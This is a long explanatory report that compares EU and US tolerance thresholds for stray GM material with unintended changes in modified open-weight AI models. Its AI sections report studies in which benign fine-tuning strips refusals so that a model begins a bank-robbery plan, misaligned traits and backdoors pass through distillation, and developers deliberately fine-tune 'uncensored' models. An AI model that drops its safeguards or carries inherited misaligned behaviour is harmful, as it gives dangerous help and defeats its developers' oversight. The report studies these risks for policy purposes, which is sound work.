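# GM contamination thresholds as a precedent for tolerating unintended capabilities in modified open-weight AI models

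## What is adventitious presence, and what would be its counterpart in an AI model?

Adventitious presence is the unintended presence of genetically modified (GM) material in a crop, seed lot or food that its producer means to keep conventional. GM plants carry DNA that scientists inserted in a laboratory. Farmers grow them in the same districts as conventional plants, and merchants move both through the same storage facilities and ships, so traces of one end up in the other. The European Union, for example, accepts traces without a label if they are below a set percentage and the producer can show that it took steps to avoid them.

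Something similar happens to artificial intelligence (AI) models that developers publish for anyone to download and alter. The altered versions sometimes lose their protections against misuse, or acquire new behaviors, without anyone intending it. It is an open question whether the rules for stray GM material could serve as a precedent for such models. No published proposal to use them this way has turned up so far, so the arguments for and against have to draw on separate evidence about crops and about models.

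### How GM material reaches a conventional crop

Harvests contained impurities, and rules tolerated them, well before GM crops existed. *Adventitious Presence* (Kershen and McHughen, 2005) applies the term to anything in a harvest other than the desired crop, including weed seeds, dirt, insects and bits of plastic or stone. US grain standards at the time let the top grade of corn contain up to 2% broken kernels and foreign material, and the association of seed certifiers counted hybrid corn as "pure seed" at an average purity of 98%. Such allowances are called tolerances, meaning levels of unintended presence below which a rule imposes no label, recall or penalty.

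GM traces can enter at almost any stage, and the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) lists seed production, cultivation, harvest, transport and processing. *Best Practice Documents for coexistence of genetically modified crops* (Czarnak-Kłos and Rodríguez-Cerezo, 2010) identifies pollen from a neighbouring field as the main route in maize. It recommends separating fields of grain maize by 15 to 50 metres to hold cross-pollination to 0.9%, the EU's labelling level, and by 105 to 500 metres to hold it to 0.1%. Volunteers, the plants that sprout from seed left behind by an earlier crop, matter little in maize. Shared machinery matters more, because a harvester that has just cut GM maize carries some of it into the next field. The document recommends flushing the machine with non-GM maize first.

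The ranking of routes changes with the crop. *Pollen- and Seed-Mediated Transgene Flow in Commercial Cotton Seed Production Fields* (2010) found that most stray GM plants in those fields came from impure seed or planting mistakes, and fewer came from pollen. Impure seed is the least visible route, because a farmer who does everything right in the field may still plant GM seed that was already in the bag.

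Traces can also be very common. *Gene flow in commercial alfalfa (Medicago sativa subsp. sativa L.) seed production*, from 2021, reports tests on 229 seed samples from the edges of 16 conventional fields. A gene for herbicide resistance turned up in 176 of them (77%), so a zero-tolerance rule would have rejected most of the samples, yet the field averages ranged from only 0.002% to 2.2%. Edge samples don't represent whole fields, since some contained far more of the gene than the bulk seed lot and others far less.

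Rules about such traces depend on two units. One is the event, which NAICC's *GLP Terminology for GE Crops* (2026) defines as the unique DNA recombination that took place in a single plant cell, from which breeders then raised a whole plant. Teaching material from the University of Nebraska-Lincoln distinguishes events by the gene inserted, its position on the chromosome and the number of copies there. The same gene inserted at a different position is therefore a different event, and a regulator may have approved only one of the two. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) lists each event under its own code.

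The other unit is the seed lot. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for sampling and detection of genetically modified organisms* (2004) defines it as a specified quantity of seed, physically identifiable and uniform, no larger than the legal maximum. Inspectors sample and test the lot as a whole. A finding of 0.3% therefore applies to a particular event in a particular lot, and the inspector can hold that lot back.

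Kershen and McHughen stress that regulators have already judged approved GM crops favourably on food safety and the environment before any trace goes astray. The remaining concerns are economic ones about contracts, export markets and customer preferences. Traces of unapproved crops, however, are likely to lead to recalls. The generous tolerances thus apply to crops that regulators have already assessed, which matters for the comparison with AI models.

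### Open weights and the models people make from them

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and freely modify. The training data and code often stay private. The developer can't recall the weights after releasing them.

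The released model is the base model for whatever others build on it, and each result is a derivative model. (Researchers sometimes reserve "base model" for a version that has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests. Here it normally means one that has.) People make derivatives in four main ways:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, for instance medical questions. A cheap variant called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter.
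- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for example by averaging them.
- Compression makes a model smaller or cheaper to run. The commonest form, quantization, stores each weight with less precision.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

The resulting families are large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. One of them, an IBM model, had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes. All the later generations descended from two of the fine-tunes.

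Laufer and colleagues also come closest to this comparison. They describe model families in the language of genetics, with inheritance and mutation, and find that related models resemble one another more than random pairs do. But the "DNA" in their study is the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task. They did not compare the weights, and they propose no tolerance threshold. Their work shows that biological terms can describe how models descend from one another, but not that a seed regulator's rules would fit models.

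### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability is something a model can do. A safeguard is training, or selection of training data, meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. People often confuse the two when they say that a model "became dangerous", but gaining a capability is a different kind of accident from losing a safeguard.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they briefly fine-tuned it on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers from a standard public dataset, it responded to the same question by beginning a numbered plan, starting with research into the bank's security. The model still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems instead.

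The everyday examples contain nothing to suggest that robbing banks is acceptable, and the model is unlikely to have learned how to plan a robbery from such a short course of ordinary instructions. It almost certainly had that ability already, and the fine-tuning removed the safeguard that had kept it hidden. Safeguard failures usually expose existing abilities in this way.

### Three possible counterparts

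The bank-robbery case is an example of the best-documented candidate, a refusal weakened by harmless fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues tested whether such a model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or can distinguish them and answers anyway. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate the two kinds of request using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, had risen by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. Yet in all 138, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly when applied at the end of the user's request. The change appeared a few steps later, just before the answer begins, where the internal activity for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side.

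*DataShield* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion by a different analysis: after benign fine-tuning, harmful and benign prompts remain clearly separable inside the model, but its tendency to comply grows. A probe can show that a model's internal states carry information without showing that the model uses it, so neither study proves that the original safeguard is intact. Both studies do make it hard to describe the change as contamination, because nothing foreign entered the model. The change is more like a crop variety losing a trait its breeder worked to introduce, which is a kind of purity problem that a test for foreign DNA would not detect.

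A trait inherited from another model looks much more like stray pollen or impure seed. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of inheritance, called subliminal learning, through distillation in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also favoured owls when asked about animals. The same thing happened when the teacher's trait was broadly misaligned behaviour, a general tendency to act against what its developers want.

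It is less clear how far this reaches. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the traits in the study were simple and the mechanism needs further work. The effect appears most consistently when teacher and student descend from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which also cites newer work in which a trait crossed between different models when the teacher's material covered a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) can also travel this way. However, the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the whole effect to one fine-tuning method, LoRA. If that is right, the route is narrower than it first seemed, although LoRA is a very common way to make derivatives.

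The remaining candidate is dangerous knowledge that survives or returns after a developer has tried to exclude it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) survey two ways to exclude such knowledge. A developer can filter the training data so that the model is never trained on the dangerous material, or can train the finished model to "unlearn" it. Knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it. Filtering has a mixed record. In some experiments it sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but one test of the method on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss found it ineffective. It seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether a model could assemble an unsafe capability from documents that each passed the filter as harmless.

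Of the three, this one fits the farmer's situation best, because a producer takes reasonable care to keep something out and some gets in anyway. It is also the one in which what gets in is dangerous in itself and, unlike an approved GM crop, has not been cleared by a regulator beforehand.

### Where accident ends

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that someone fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" brings up many. The precedent does not cover these models, just as a farmer who sows GM seed cannot call the crop adventitious. The *Guidance Notes* on the EU rules, issued by the British Food Standards Agency and Defra in the mid-2000s, state that intentional use requires a label at any level. The thresholds do not cover deliberate mixing, lack of due diligence, or supplies of unknown origin. Excluding supplies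 of unknown origin would affect many AI models, because about a third of those that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face had no model card, the page on which a developer normally documents a model.

Some cases are neither clearly accidental nor clearly deliberate. One reason is that the parties involved can have different intentions. A farmer plants a GM crop on purpose, but its pollen is adventitious for the neighbour who didn't want it. Similarly, one developer might plant a backdoor in a teacher model and another might inherit it in good faith. Presence that began by accident can also stop being accidental once someone knows about it. Kershen and McHughen describe the Canadian patent case against the farmer Percy Schmeiser, who lost because the courts found that he had saved and planted seed which he knew, or should have known, carried a patented gene. Replanting it was a choice,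 however the gene first arrived. A developer who learns that a derivative has stopped refusing harmful requests, and keeps distributing it, is in a similar position.

Carelessness is harder to classify. Researchers had reported by 2024 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a developer who doesn't check for this today may not intend the result but could easily have foreseen it. Under the farm rules, the result would probably not count as adventitious, because operators must show that they took appropriate steps to avoid it.

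For truly unintended changes, the precedent raises the separate questions of whether a small amount may be tolerated at all, given what the capability could do in the wrong hands, and whether anyone could measure it. A seed inspector samples a seed lot, tests for a specific genetic modification and reports a percentage. For a model, the "amount" might be the share of harmful requests it answers, the strength of an inherited habit, or its score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and it isn't obvious that a low figure on any of these means a small risk. A trait might be easy to measure but too dangerous to allow, or harmless enough to allow in traces that no test can find.

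## How much unintended GM material do regulators tolerate, and on what conditions?

The amount of unintended GM material the European Union tolerates depends on whether it has approved the GM crop and on whether the material turns up in food, animal feed or seed. The best-known threshold, 0.9%, applies to approved crops in food and feed, and determines only whether the product needs a label. The limit is zero for most unapproved crops.

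### Approved crops and the 0.9% rule

The European Union's food and feed regulation, which took effect in 2004, requires food made from GM crops to be labelled "genetically modified". A producer can omit the label for an ingredient if GM material makes up no more than 0.9% of that ingredient and the material's presence is "adventitious or technically unavoidable". Technically unavoidable means that the material remained even though the producer took appropriate steps to avoid it. The same threshold and conditions apply to animal feed.

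The limit applies to each ingredient, so a producer can't avoid the label by mixing a GM ingredient with non-GM ones. Suppose soy makes up a tenth of a breakfast cereal and 5% of the soy is GM. The cereal as a whole is only 0.5% GM, but it needs a label because the soy is well over the limit.

Food with a GM trace that meets the conditions needs no label, so shoppers can't tell an unlabelled product containing 0.8% GM material from one containing none.

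A separate part of the regulation covers safety. Nobody may sell a GM food in the EU without an authorisation. Applicants must show that the food does not harm people, animals or the environment, does not mislead consumers and is not nutritionally worse than the food it replaces. They must also supply a method for detecting the event, and samples to check the method against. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the evidence, and authorisations must be renewed every ten years. The 0.9% exemption removes only the duty to label. A producer may sell an approved GM food at any concentration if it is labelled.

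A 2004 answer in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, described GM labelling as "a consumer choice measure and not for food safety reasons". According to the answer, a threshold was necessary so that companies would know when a trace of GM material obliged them to label. The earlier threshold had been 1%.

A Bavarian beekeeper's case shows that the EU's tolerance thresholds do not exempt food from authorisation. Karl Heinz Bablok harvested pollen from hives 500 metres from plots where the state of Bavaria was growing a GM maize, MON 810, for research. Tests in 2005 found the maize's DNA in the pollen, which Bablok had been selling as a food supplement, and very small amounts in some of the honey. The maize had been legally on the European market since 1998. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Honey and food supplements containing pollen derived from a GMO are foodstuffs* (2011)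 explains that honey and supplements containing the pollen still needed an authorisation, however little GM material they contained and whether or not it had got in by accident. According to Lexgo's *ECJ preliminary ruling on honey containing traces of GM products*, the Court refused to extend the tolerance thresholds to authorisation by analogy. A European Parliament summary records that the Commission, the EU's executive, later proposed to define pollen as a constituent of honey instead of an ingredient. That change would help beekeepers but would not introduce a tolerance for unauthorised food.

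The 0.9% rule is therefore not a sufficient precedent for AI by itself. A regulator who copied only the percentage would be tolerating small amounts of something nobody had assessed.

### Who has to prove care

The producer has to show that it took appropriate steps to avoid GM material, so inspectors don't have to prove carelessness. The regulation does not list which steps count as appropriate, so much depends on how national agencies interpret it.

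Koester (2005), in *EU will not accept tolerance levels*, described a case in which a German agency sampled a breakfast cereal containing soy and measured 0.6% and 0.7% GM DNA, both below the threshold. In the manufacturer's quality files, the inspectors then found earlier test results of 0.4% and 0.1%, and a laboratory report from the supplier that gave 0.3%. They concluded that the company had knowingly used soy with some GM content, so the presence could not be adventitious. The company objected that it had bought the soy as "non-GMO", but the agency replied that this was a matter between the company and its supplier.

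The company could still argue that the presence was technically unavoidable, but the agency wanted proof that no equivalent ingredient with less than 0.1% GM material was available on the market. It would accept that a trace was adventitious without further evidence only if the level was below 0.1%. In practice, the limit for a company that knew its test results was therefore much closer to 0.1% than to 0.9%.

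Koester was a company director writing for a non-GM trade publication, and the article recommends buying certified non-GM ingredients. It covers only one agency, in the second year of a new regulation, so other authorities may have been more lenient. But the agency's argument follows fairly naturally from the wording of the regulation, which makes the exemption depend on both how the material got there and how much there is.

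The case also shows why a manufacturer might avoid testing its soy, since the company's own tests counted against it. Not testing would have been risky too, because a manufacturer without test results would have struggled to show that it had taken any steps at all.

The same argument rules out "blending down". Suppose a trader mixes 10 tonnes of soy that is 5% GM with 90 tonnes that contain none. The mixture is 0.5% GM, which is under the limit. But the trader added the GM soy deliberately and could have left it out, so its presence is neither adventitious nor technically unavoidable. The mixture needs a label, even though a laboratory could not tell it apart from a lot that picked up 0.5% by accident.

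Both points have plausible counterparts in AI. Like the cereal maker, a developer who knowingly released a weakened model could defend the release only by showing that no cleaner version was feasible. Merging a model that had lost its safeguards with one that had kept them, just to bring the average under a limit, would be blending down.

### Crops without approval

By default, the EU tolerates no traces of a GM crop it has not approved. *Limits of the current EU regulatory framework on GMOs* (Roïz, 2014), written for the vegetable oil industry's association, Fediol, points out that this holds even after EFSA has given a favourable opinion on the crop's safety. Until the crop is formally authorised, a shipment containing traces must come off the market. The EU has made three limited exceptions.

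The most generous has expired. Article 47 of the 2003 regulation, headed *Transitional measures for adventitious or technically unavoidable presence of genetically modified material*, allowed up to 0.5% of unauthorised GM material in food or feed, on four conditions:

- The presence was adventitious or technically unavoidable, and the operator could demonstrate this in the same way as under the 0.9% rule.
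- EFSA or an earlier EU scientific committee had given a favourable opinion on the material before the regulation took effect.
- The EU had not rejected the application for its authorisation.
- A detection method was publicly available.

The article applied for three years, until April 2007. During that time, it came closer than any other EU rule to a general tolerance for unapproved material, but it covered only crops that scientists had already assessed favourably.

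Another exception covered crops that companies had stopped selling. Bayer, Monsanto and Syngenta had replaced five early GM products and did not want to renew their approvals, but traces were likely to linger in the supply. Bionity's *EU approves low level adventitious presence in GM products* (2007) reports that a committee of member states voted in March 2007 to tolerate traces of up to 0.9%. The tolerance was originally due to end in April 2012. British law, which kept the EU's rules when the United Kingdom left, now gives December 2025 as the end date for the three oilseed rape products, which suggests that lawmakers expected traces to remain for many years after the products were withdrawn.

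The exception that matters most today is the "technical zero" of 0.1% in animal feed, which the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 619/2011* (2011) introduced. National laboratories had been sampling feed and interpreting the results in different ways, so the same cargo could pass in one country and fail in another. The Commission chose 0.1% because it is the lowest level at which official laboratories get consistent results. The level applies to GM material whose EU approval has lapsed, and to material whose approval is pending if it meets these conditions:

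- A country outside the EU has authorised it for sale.
- The EU application is valid and has been pending for more than three months.
- EFSA has not identified it as likely to harm health or the environment at levels below 0.1%.
- The EU's reference laboratory has validated and published a test that measures the event.
- Certified reference material, against which laboratories can check their results, is available to anyone.

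Laboratories report a result as *x* ± *U*, where *x* is the measured share of one event and *U* is the measurement uncertainty. The feed breaks the rules only if *x* − *U* is 0.1% or more. For example, if a laboratory measures 0.13% with an uncertainty of 0.04 percentage points, the difference is 0.09% and the feed passes. At 0.15% with the same uncertainty, it fails. This gives the importer the benefit of the doubt, so some feed with slightly more than 0.1% will pass.

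Officials still have to record findings below the limit and report them every year, or without delay if they recur over three months. The 0.9% labelling rule for approved crops has no such requirement. For AI models, where a small effect might be an early sign of a larger one, this combination of tolerance and reporting looks more useful than the labelling rule.

The technical zero, which the European Commission presents as a uniform way of applying zero tolerance, covers only feed. Most imported commodities likely to contain GM material go to animals, so the Commission saw a greater risk to trade in feed than in food. Exporting countries had warned that separating grain for food from grain for feed would be impractical and costly, according to GMWatch's *Zero tolerance of unapproved GMOs under continuing attack*. Roïz considered the technical zero too narrow to give importers legal certainty.

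In 2013, when a plan to extend the 0.1% level from feed to food was reportedly under discussion, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth Europe, retailers and food industry groups wrote to the Commission to object. In the letter, reproduced in GMWatch's *Keep zero tolerance of unapproved GMOs* (2013), they warned that "unauthorised and untested" GM material would enter the food chain. The feed rules cover a crop awaiting EU authorisation only if another country has already authorised it, so "untested" would have been too strong if the plan had copied those conditions. But the EU's own assessment could still be unfinished, and the signatories were right that a limit chosen for the convenience of laboratories does not establish safety.

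### The American rule

The United States allows much more. Its disclosure standard requires labels on "bioengineered" food, a legal term somewhat narrower than GM. The standard exempts food in which no ingredient intentionally contains bioengineered material, and allows for an "inadvertent or technically unavoidable" presence of up to 5% in each ingredient. It also exempts restaurants and very small manufacturers altogether.

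American producers also have an easier time showing that they took care. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *BE Frequently Asked Questions* treats the presence of bioengineered material as inadvertent if it occurs despite "reasonable and customary practices" for keeping bioengineered and conventional crops apart. Its example is a little bioengineered corn left in a combine harvester after the farmer has made a reasonable effort to clean it out. If a cracker manufacturer runs out of a conventional ingredient and substitutes a bioengineered one, the presence is intentional and the manufacturer must disclose it. A producer who follows normal industry practice would therefore qualify, whereas the German agency wanted to know whether anyone was selling a purer ingredient.

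| Product | Status of the GM material | Unintended presence allowed | Consequence above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU food and feed | Approved | Up to 0.9% of each ingredient | Label |
| EU feed | Approval pending or lapsed, other conditions met | Below 0.1%, after subtracting measurement uncertainty | Feed is non-compliant |
| EU feed | Any other unapproved material | None | Feed is non-compliant |
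| EU food | Unapproved | None | Food is non-compliant |
| US food | Bioengineered | Up to 5% of each ingredient | Disclosure |

In another part of the American standard, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) decided that food does not "contain" modified genetic material if a test can't detect any. This exempted many highly refined products, such as sugar from bioengineered beets. (Roïz notes that the EU requires a label on refined oil from a GM crop even if no trace of the modification remains, because its rule is based on where the oil came from.) Grocery retailers and campaign groups sued, and on October 31, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour on this point.

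According to Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026), the court reasoned that a negative test does not prove a food contains no bioengineered material, because detection methods differ in how small an amount they can find. USDA had not specified how sensitive the method had to be. The judges nonetheless held that another provision of the law lets the department decide how much bioengineered material makes a food "bioengineered". Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) adds that such a standard could use a limit of detection. The department may therefore disregard amounts too small to detect, as long as it does not declare them absent.

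The practical effect may be small. Government lawyers called the error minor and told the district court that USDA could adopt the same rule again on the correct legal basis. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the department aimed to publish a proposal in August, and that both sides had agreed to let the old exemption lapse on January 1, 2028. The regulations in force in mid-August still contained the exemption and the 5% allowance.

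The distinction is still useful for AI, because an evaluation that fails to elicit a dangerous capability from a model doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A regulator could reasonably decide to act only on what a specified test finds, but it would have to defend that as a choice about acceptable risk.

### Why seed is harder

Pollen, shared machinery and transport all add to any GM material already in the seed. If the harvest has to stay below 0.9%, the seed must start well below that.

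Times Higher Education's copy of *DG Environment's General Reply to Petitions on the Establishment of Labelling Thresholds* (2005), a statement from the Commission's environment department, describes how the EU tried to work out a threshold for seed. In 2001 the Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Plants whether seed with up to 0.3% GM content for cross-pollinating species, and up to 0.5% for self-pollinating ones, would produce crops whose food could stay within the 1% threshold that then applied. The committee estimated how much GM material would be present at each stage of production for oilseed rape, maize and sugar beet, and concluded that the food could stay within that limit. It confirmed this opinion when the food threshold dropped to 0.9%.

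Seed with 0.3% GM material leaves about 0.6 percentage points of the 0.9% threshold for later contamination, and seed with 0.5% leaves 0.4. Self-pollinating plants can start higher because they take up less pollen from other fields.

The budget also determines who pays to limit GM contamination. A strict seed limit means more isolation and testing for seed companies, while a loose one leaves farmers less room for error, so they must do more to keep their crops apart from neighbouring GM crops. The Commission meant to apply the thresholds only to crops it had authorised for cultivation after a full risk assessment, so the argument was mostly about these costs.

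On September 8, 2004, the European Commission shelved a proposal to set labelling thresholds for GM material in seed. Cronin (2004), in *GM labelling plan goes to seed following Commission divisions*, reported that the commissioners for environment and agriculture, Margot Wallström and Franz Fischler, wanted labels on maize and oilseed rape seed containing at least 0.3% GM material. Their colleagues for food safety, trade and research thought this would cost the industry too much and preferred 0.5%. A spokesman said the information on economic effects was not detailed enough. Campaigners against GM crops welcomed the delay, while the biotechnology lobby EuropaBio regretted it. Denmark had already passed a law with a threshold of 0.1%, which Cronin describes as the lowest detectable level. The minister behind that law, Mariann Fischer Boel, was about to become the EU's agriculture commissioner.

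Seed had no threshold, so the general rules applied to it in full. The environment department explained in 2005 that a seed lot containing any GM seed authorised for cultivation had to carry a GM label, and a lot containing any other GM seed could not be sold. One odd result was that a crop approved for import but not for planting could make up 0.9% of an unlabelled food ingredient, yet a far smaller trace of it would make a seed lot unsellable.

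Seed companies were still asking for a threshold in 2012. In a position paper, *Presence of EU-approved GMOs in seed* (2012), their European association, Euroseeds, complained that the Commission had been promising one for more than ten years. It argued that GM traces are an impurity like any other, and that EU seed law already sets tolerances for other impurities because seed grows in open fields. Euroseeds proposed a uniform maximum of 0.4%, which it said would let farmers stay below 0.9% in the harvest. Unlike the Commission's plan, the proposal would cover crops approved only for import as well as those approved for planting, and would ban the sale of seed lots above 0.4% even if they were labelled. Euroseeds also wanted a binding protocol for sampling and testing, because a seed lot's legal status could depend on which country tested it.

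The EU apparently still has no GM threshold for seed. In June 2026 its governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to replace several directives on seed and other plant reproductive material with a single regulation. EUbusiness' *EU reaches provisional deal on new rules for plant reproductive material* (2026) lists simpler procedures, stronger traceability and lighter rules for locally adapted varieties among the deal's aims, but no GM threshold. The deal needs formal adoption, and the new rules will start to apply only four years after they enter into force.

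For open-weight models, the reasoning behind the seed proposals may be more instructive than the percentages. A base model resembles seed in that its flaws can pass to everything people build on it, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than its derivatives. But the scientific committee could estimate how much GM material each stage of farming adds and work back from the harvest to a limit for seed. A regulator of AI models would need similar estimates of how much each round of fine-tuning, merging or compression weakens a safeguard, and those effects may not add together as simply.

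## How is a trace of GM material measured, and where do the percentages come from?

The two main percentages in the EU's rules have different origins. The 0.1% level for unapproved material in feed is the lowest that official laboratories can measure consistently. The 0.9% labelling threshold is nine times as high, so laboratories could have enforced a stricter one. For both, inspectors can't test every kernel in a shipload of maize, so they estimate the GM share from a few kilograms of grain.

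### From the lot to the test tube

Inspectors take small portions from different parts of the lot and mix them into a bulk sample. They send part of it to the laboratory, which grinds it into a uniform powder. The European Commission's 2004 sampling guidance also describes a "counter sample", which the authorities keep in case someone disputes the result.

The European Commission's 2011 feed regulation assumes that GM material is unevenly spread through a cargo, so it requires a combined sample of at least 35,000 grains, of which at least 10,000 go to the laboratory. Ten thousand maize kernels weigh about 3 kilograms, while 10,000 rapeseeds weigh only 40 grams. For seed, the European Commission (2020) advises sampling more often when the lot comes from a country that grows a high proportion of GM crops.

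The laboratory then extracts DNA from small portions of the powder. *Verification of analytical methods for GMO testing when implementing interlaboratory validated methods* (Hougs, Gatto and colleagues, 2017) calls this step crucial because the quality and quantity of the DNA can significantly affect the result.

To find a particular stretch of DNA, the laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies it many times. In each cycle, heat separates the two strands, short pieces of synthetic DNA called primers attach on either side of the target, and an enzyme copies the stretch between them. This roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles turn one copy into about a billion. If the target is absent, the primers have nothing to attach to.

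Laboratories usually screen first for sequences that many GM crops share. Ohne Gentechnik's *Requirements for the Scope of Testing* (2025), written for laboratories that serve a German non-GM food label, gives two such sequences for maize: the 35S promoter, which switches an inserted gene on, and the NOS terminator, which marks where the gene ends. If the laboratory finds either and estimates more than 0.1%, it then identifies the GM maize. A GM maize with neither sequence would pass this screen at any concentration.

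Screening doesn't show which event is present, so the laboratory then runs an event-specific test. This test targets the junction, unique to each event, between the inserted DNA and the plant's own.

To get a percentage, the laboratory runs two reactions, one for the event and one for a gene that every maize plant has. A fluorescent signal grows as the copies accumulate, and the machine records the cycle at which it crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose the signal for the maize gene crosses at cycle 22 and the signal for the event at cycle 32. Ten extra doublings multiply the copies by 1,024, so the powder contains about one copy of the event for every thousand copies of the maize gene, or 0.1%. An error of one cycle would double or halve that figure. Real reactions also fall a little short of doubling, so the laboratory calibrates its measurement by running the same test on reference material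 of known GM content.

A company applying for EU approval must supply a detection method and samples. *Annex I Method Validation* (2020), part of the EU's detailed rules on applications, also requires information about the company's own testing of the method. The EU's reference laboratory then validates the method before the EU decides on the application. Regulators therefore have a working test for every event they approve, but they may have none for an event that nobody has submitted. The equivalent for open-weight models would be to require developers to publish a test of each safeguard along with the weights.

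### Why 0.1%?

Laboratories distinguish between finding a trace and measuring it. Hougs and colleagues define the detection limit as the lowest amount that a test reliably finds, which in practice means that the test misses it in no more than 5% of samples. The quantification limit is the lowest amount that the test measures with acceptable accuracy, and it is normally higher.

Both limits depend on how much DNA the laboratory has. If a reaction contains 20,000 copies of the maize genome, 0.1% is 20 copies, which PCR can find easily. If heavy processing has left only 1,000 copies, 0.1% is a single copy on average, and about 37% of such reactions will contain none. A negative result therefore means little unless the laboratory also reports how much maize DNA it tested.

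The Joint Research Centre's *Technical Guidance Document on the implementation of Commission Regulation (EU) No 619/2011* explains the standard of precision on which the 0.1% level for feed is based. If a laboratory repeatedly measures material containing 0.1% GM material, the standard deviation of its results must be no more than 25% of their average, or 0.025 percentage points. The reference laboratory first runs the method 15 times, then recalculates the standard deviation from a trial in which several laboratories measure the same material. Each control laboratory must also show that it can meet the standard with its own equipment.

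Before declaring feed non-compliant, the laboratory subtracts an uncertainty of about twice this standard deviation from its measurement. A laboratory that only just meets the standard subtracts 0.05 percentage points, so it fails feed measured at 0.15% or more. A more precise laboratory, with a standard deviation of 15%, would subtract 0.03 points and fail feed from 0.13%. A cargo measured at 0.14% would pass in the first laboratory and fail in the second, although the regulation was meant to prevent such differences. The guidance tells each laboratory to calculate its own uncertainty and not to treat 0.15% as the real limit.

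The 0.1% level therefore depends on the technology of its time, and better instruments could justify a lower level without new evidence about risk.

### A percentage of what?

PCR counts copies of DNA, but the feed regulation sets its limit as a share of mass. For maize, the two figures can differ by a factor of two.

A hybrid maize kernel often inherits an event from only one parent, so only about half of its genome copies contain the event. A kilogram of purely GM hybrid maize is then 100% GM by mass but about 50% GM by DNA copies. According to the Joint Research Centre, the DNA figure is about 40% if the event came from the male parent and about 60% if it came from the female. GM soya normally carries the event on both copies of the chromosome, so the two measures agree.

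Suppose 1.4% of a maize shipment, by mass, comes from such a hybrid. The shipment's GM content is about 0.7% when measured by DNA copies. It needs a label if the 0.9% threshold refers to mass, but may not if the threshold refers to copies.

Krinke and Meunier (2017) point out in *GMO* that the EU's 2003 regulations did not specify the unit for measuring GM content. The Commission recommended DNA copies in 2004, then chose mass for the 2011 feed regulation. Laboratories that count copies therefore need a factor to convert copies to mass. *Recommendation for the unit of measurement and the measuring system* (Corbisier, Barbante and colleagues, 2017) sets out how to report GM content in line with EU law, including this conversion. Krinke and Meunier, writing for the French campaigning site Inf'OGM, accused the Commission of trying to reduce the measured GM content artificially.

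Their main example is "stacked" crops, which combine several events in one plant. Suppose a hybrid maize with three events makes up 0.8% of a shipment by mass. Each event measures about 0.4% by DNA copies, for a total of about 1.2%. Switching to mass would move this shipment from above the labelling threshold to below it. But the switch raises the result for a hybrid with one event and makes little difference for a hybrid with two. The accusation is therefore fair only for heavily stacked maize.

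Krinke and Meunier are more convincing when they say that conversion adds uncertainty. The correct factor depends on the variety and on which parent carried the event, and a laboratory testing processed food may know neither. Once grain has been ground, PCR can't show whether three events came from one stacked plant or from three different ones. The Joint Research Centre has since reported 73 conversion factors, each based on results from three or four laboratories. Most agreed well with the values expected from the plant's biology, so the Centre proposed fixed, common factors.

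The denominator can matter even more than the unit. Krinke and Meunier give the example of 100 kilograms of conventional maize feed containing half a kilogram of GM soya. The GM content is 100% if measured against the soya alone. Officials decided in 2004 that stray soya in maize feed was a "botanical impurity" and should be measured against the whole batch, so the GM content is 0.5% and the feed needs no label. In 2017 the Commission told Krinke and Meunier that it was still analysing how the labelling and feed rules fitted together.

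A tolerance for AI models would need an equally careful definition. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests is very different from one whose total output is 1% harmful answers.

### How many seeds to test

Even a perfect laboratory test can't find a GM seed that isn't in the sample. Suppose a share *p* of the seeds in a well-mixed lot is GM. The chance that one randomly chosen seed is conventional is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* seeds in a sample are conventional is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one GM seed, this must equal 5%:

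(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The inspector needs to sample 332 seeds if 0.9% of the seeds are GM, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by *p*, the fraction of seeds that are GM. The size of the lot hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample and well mixed.

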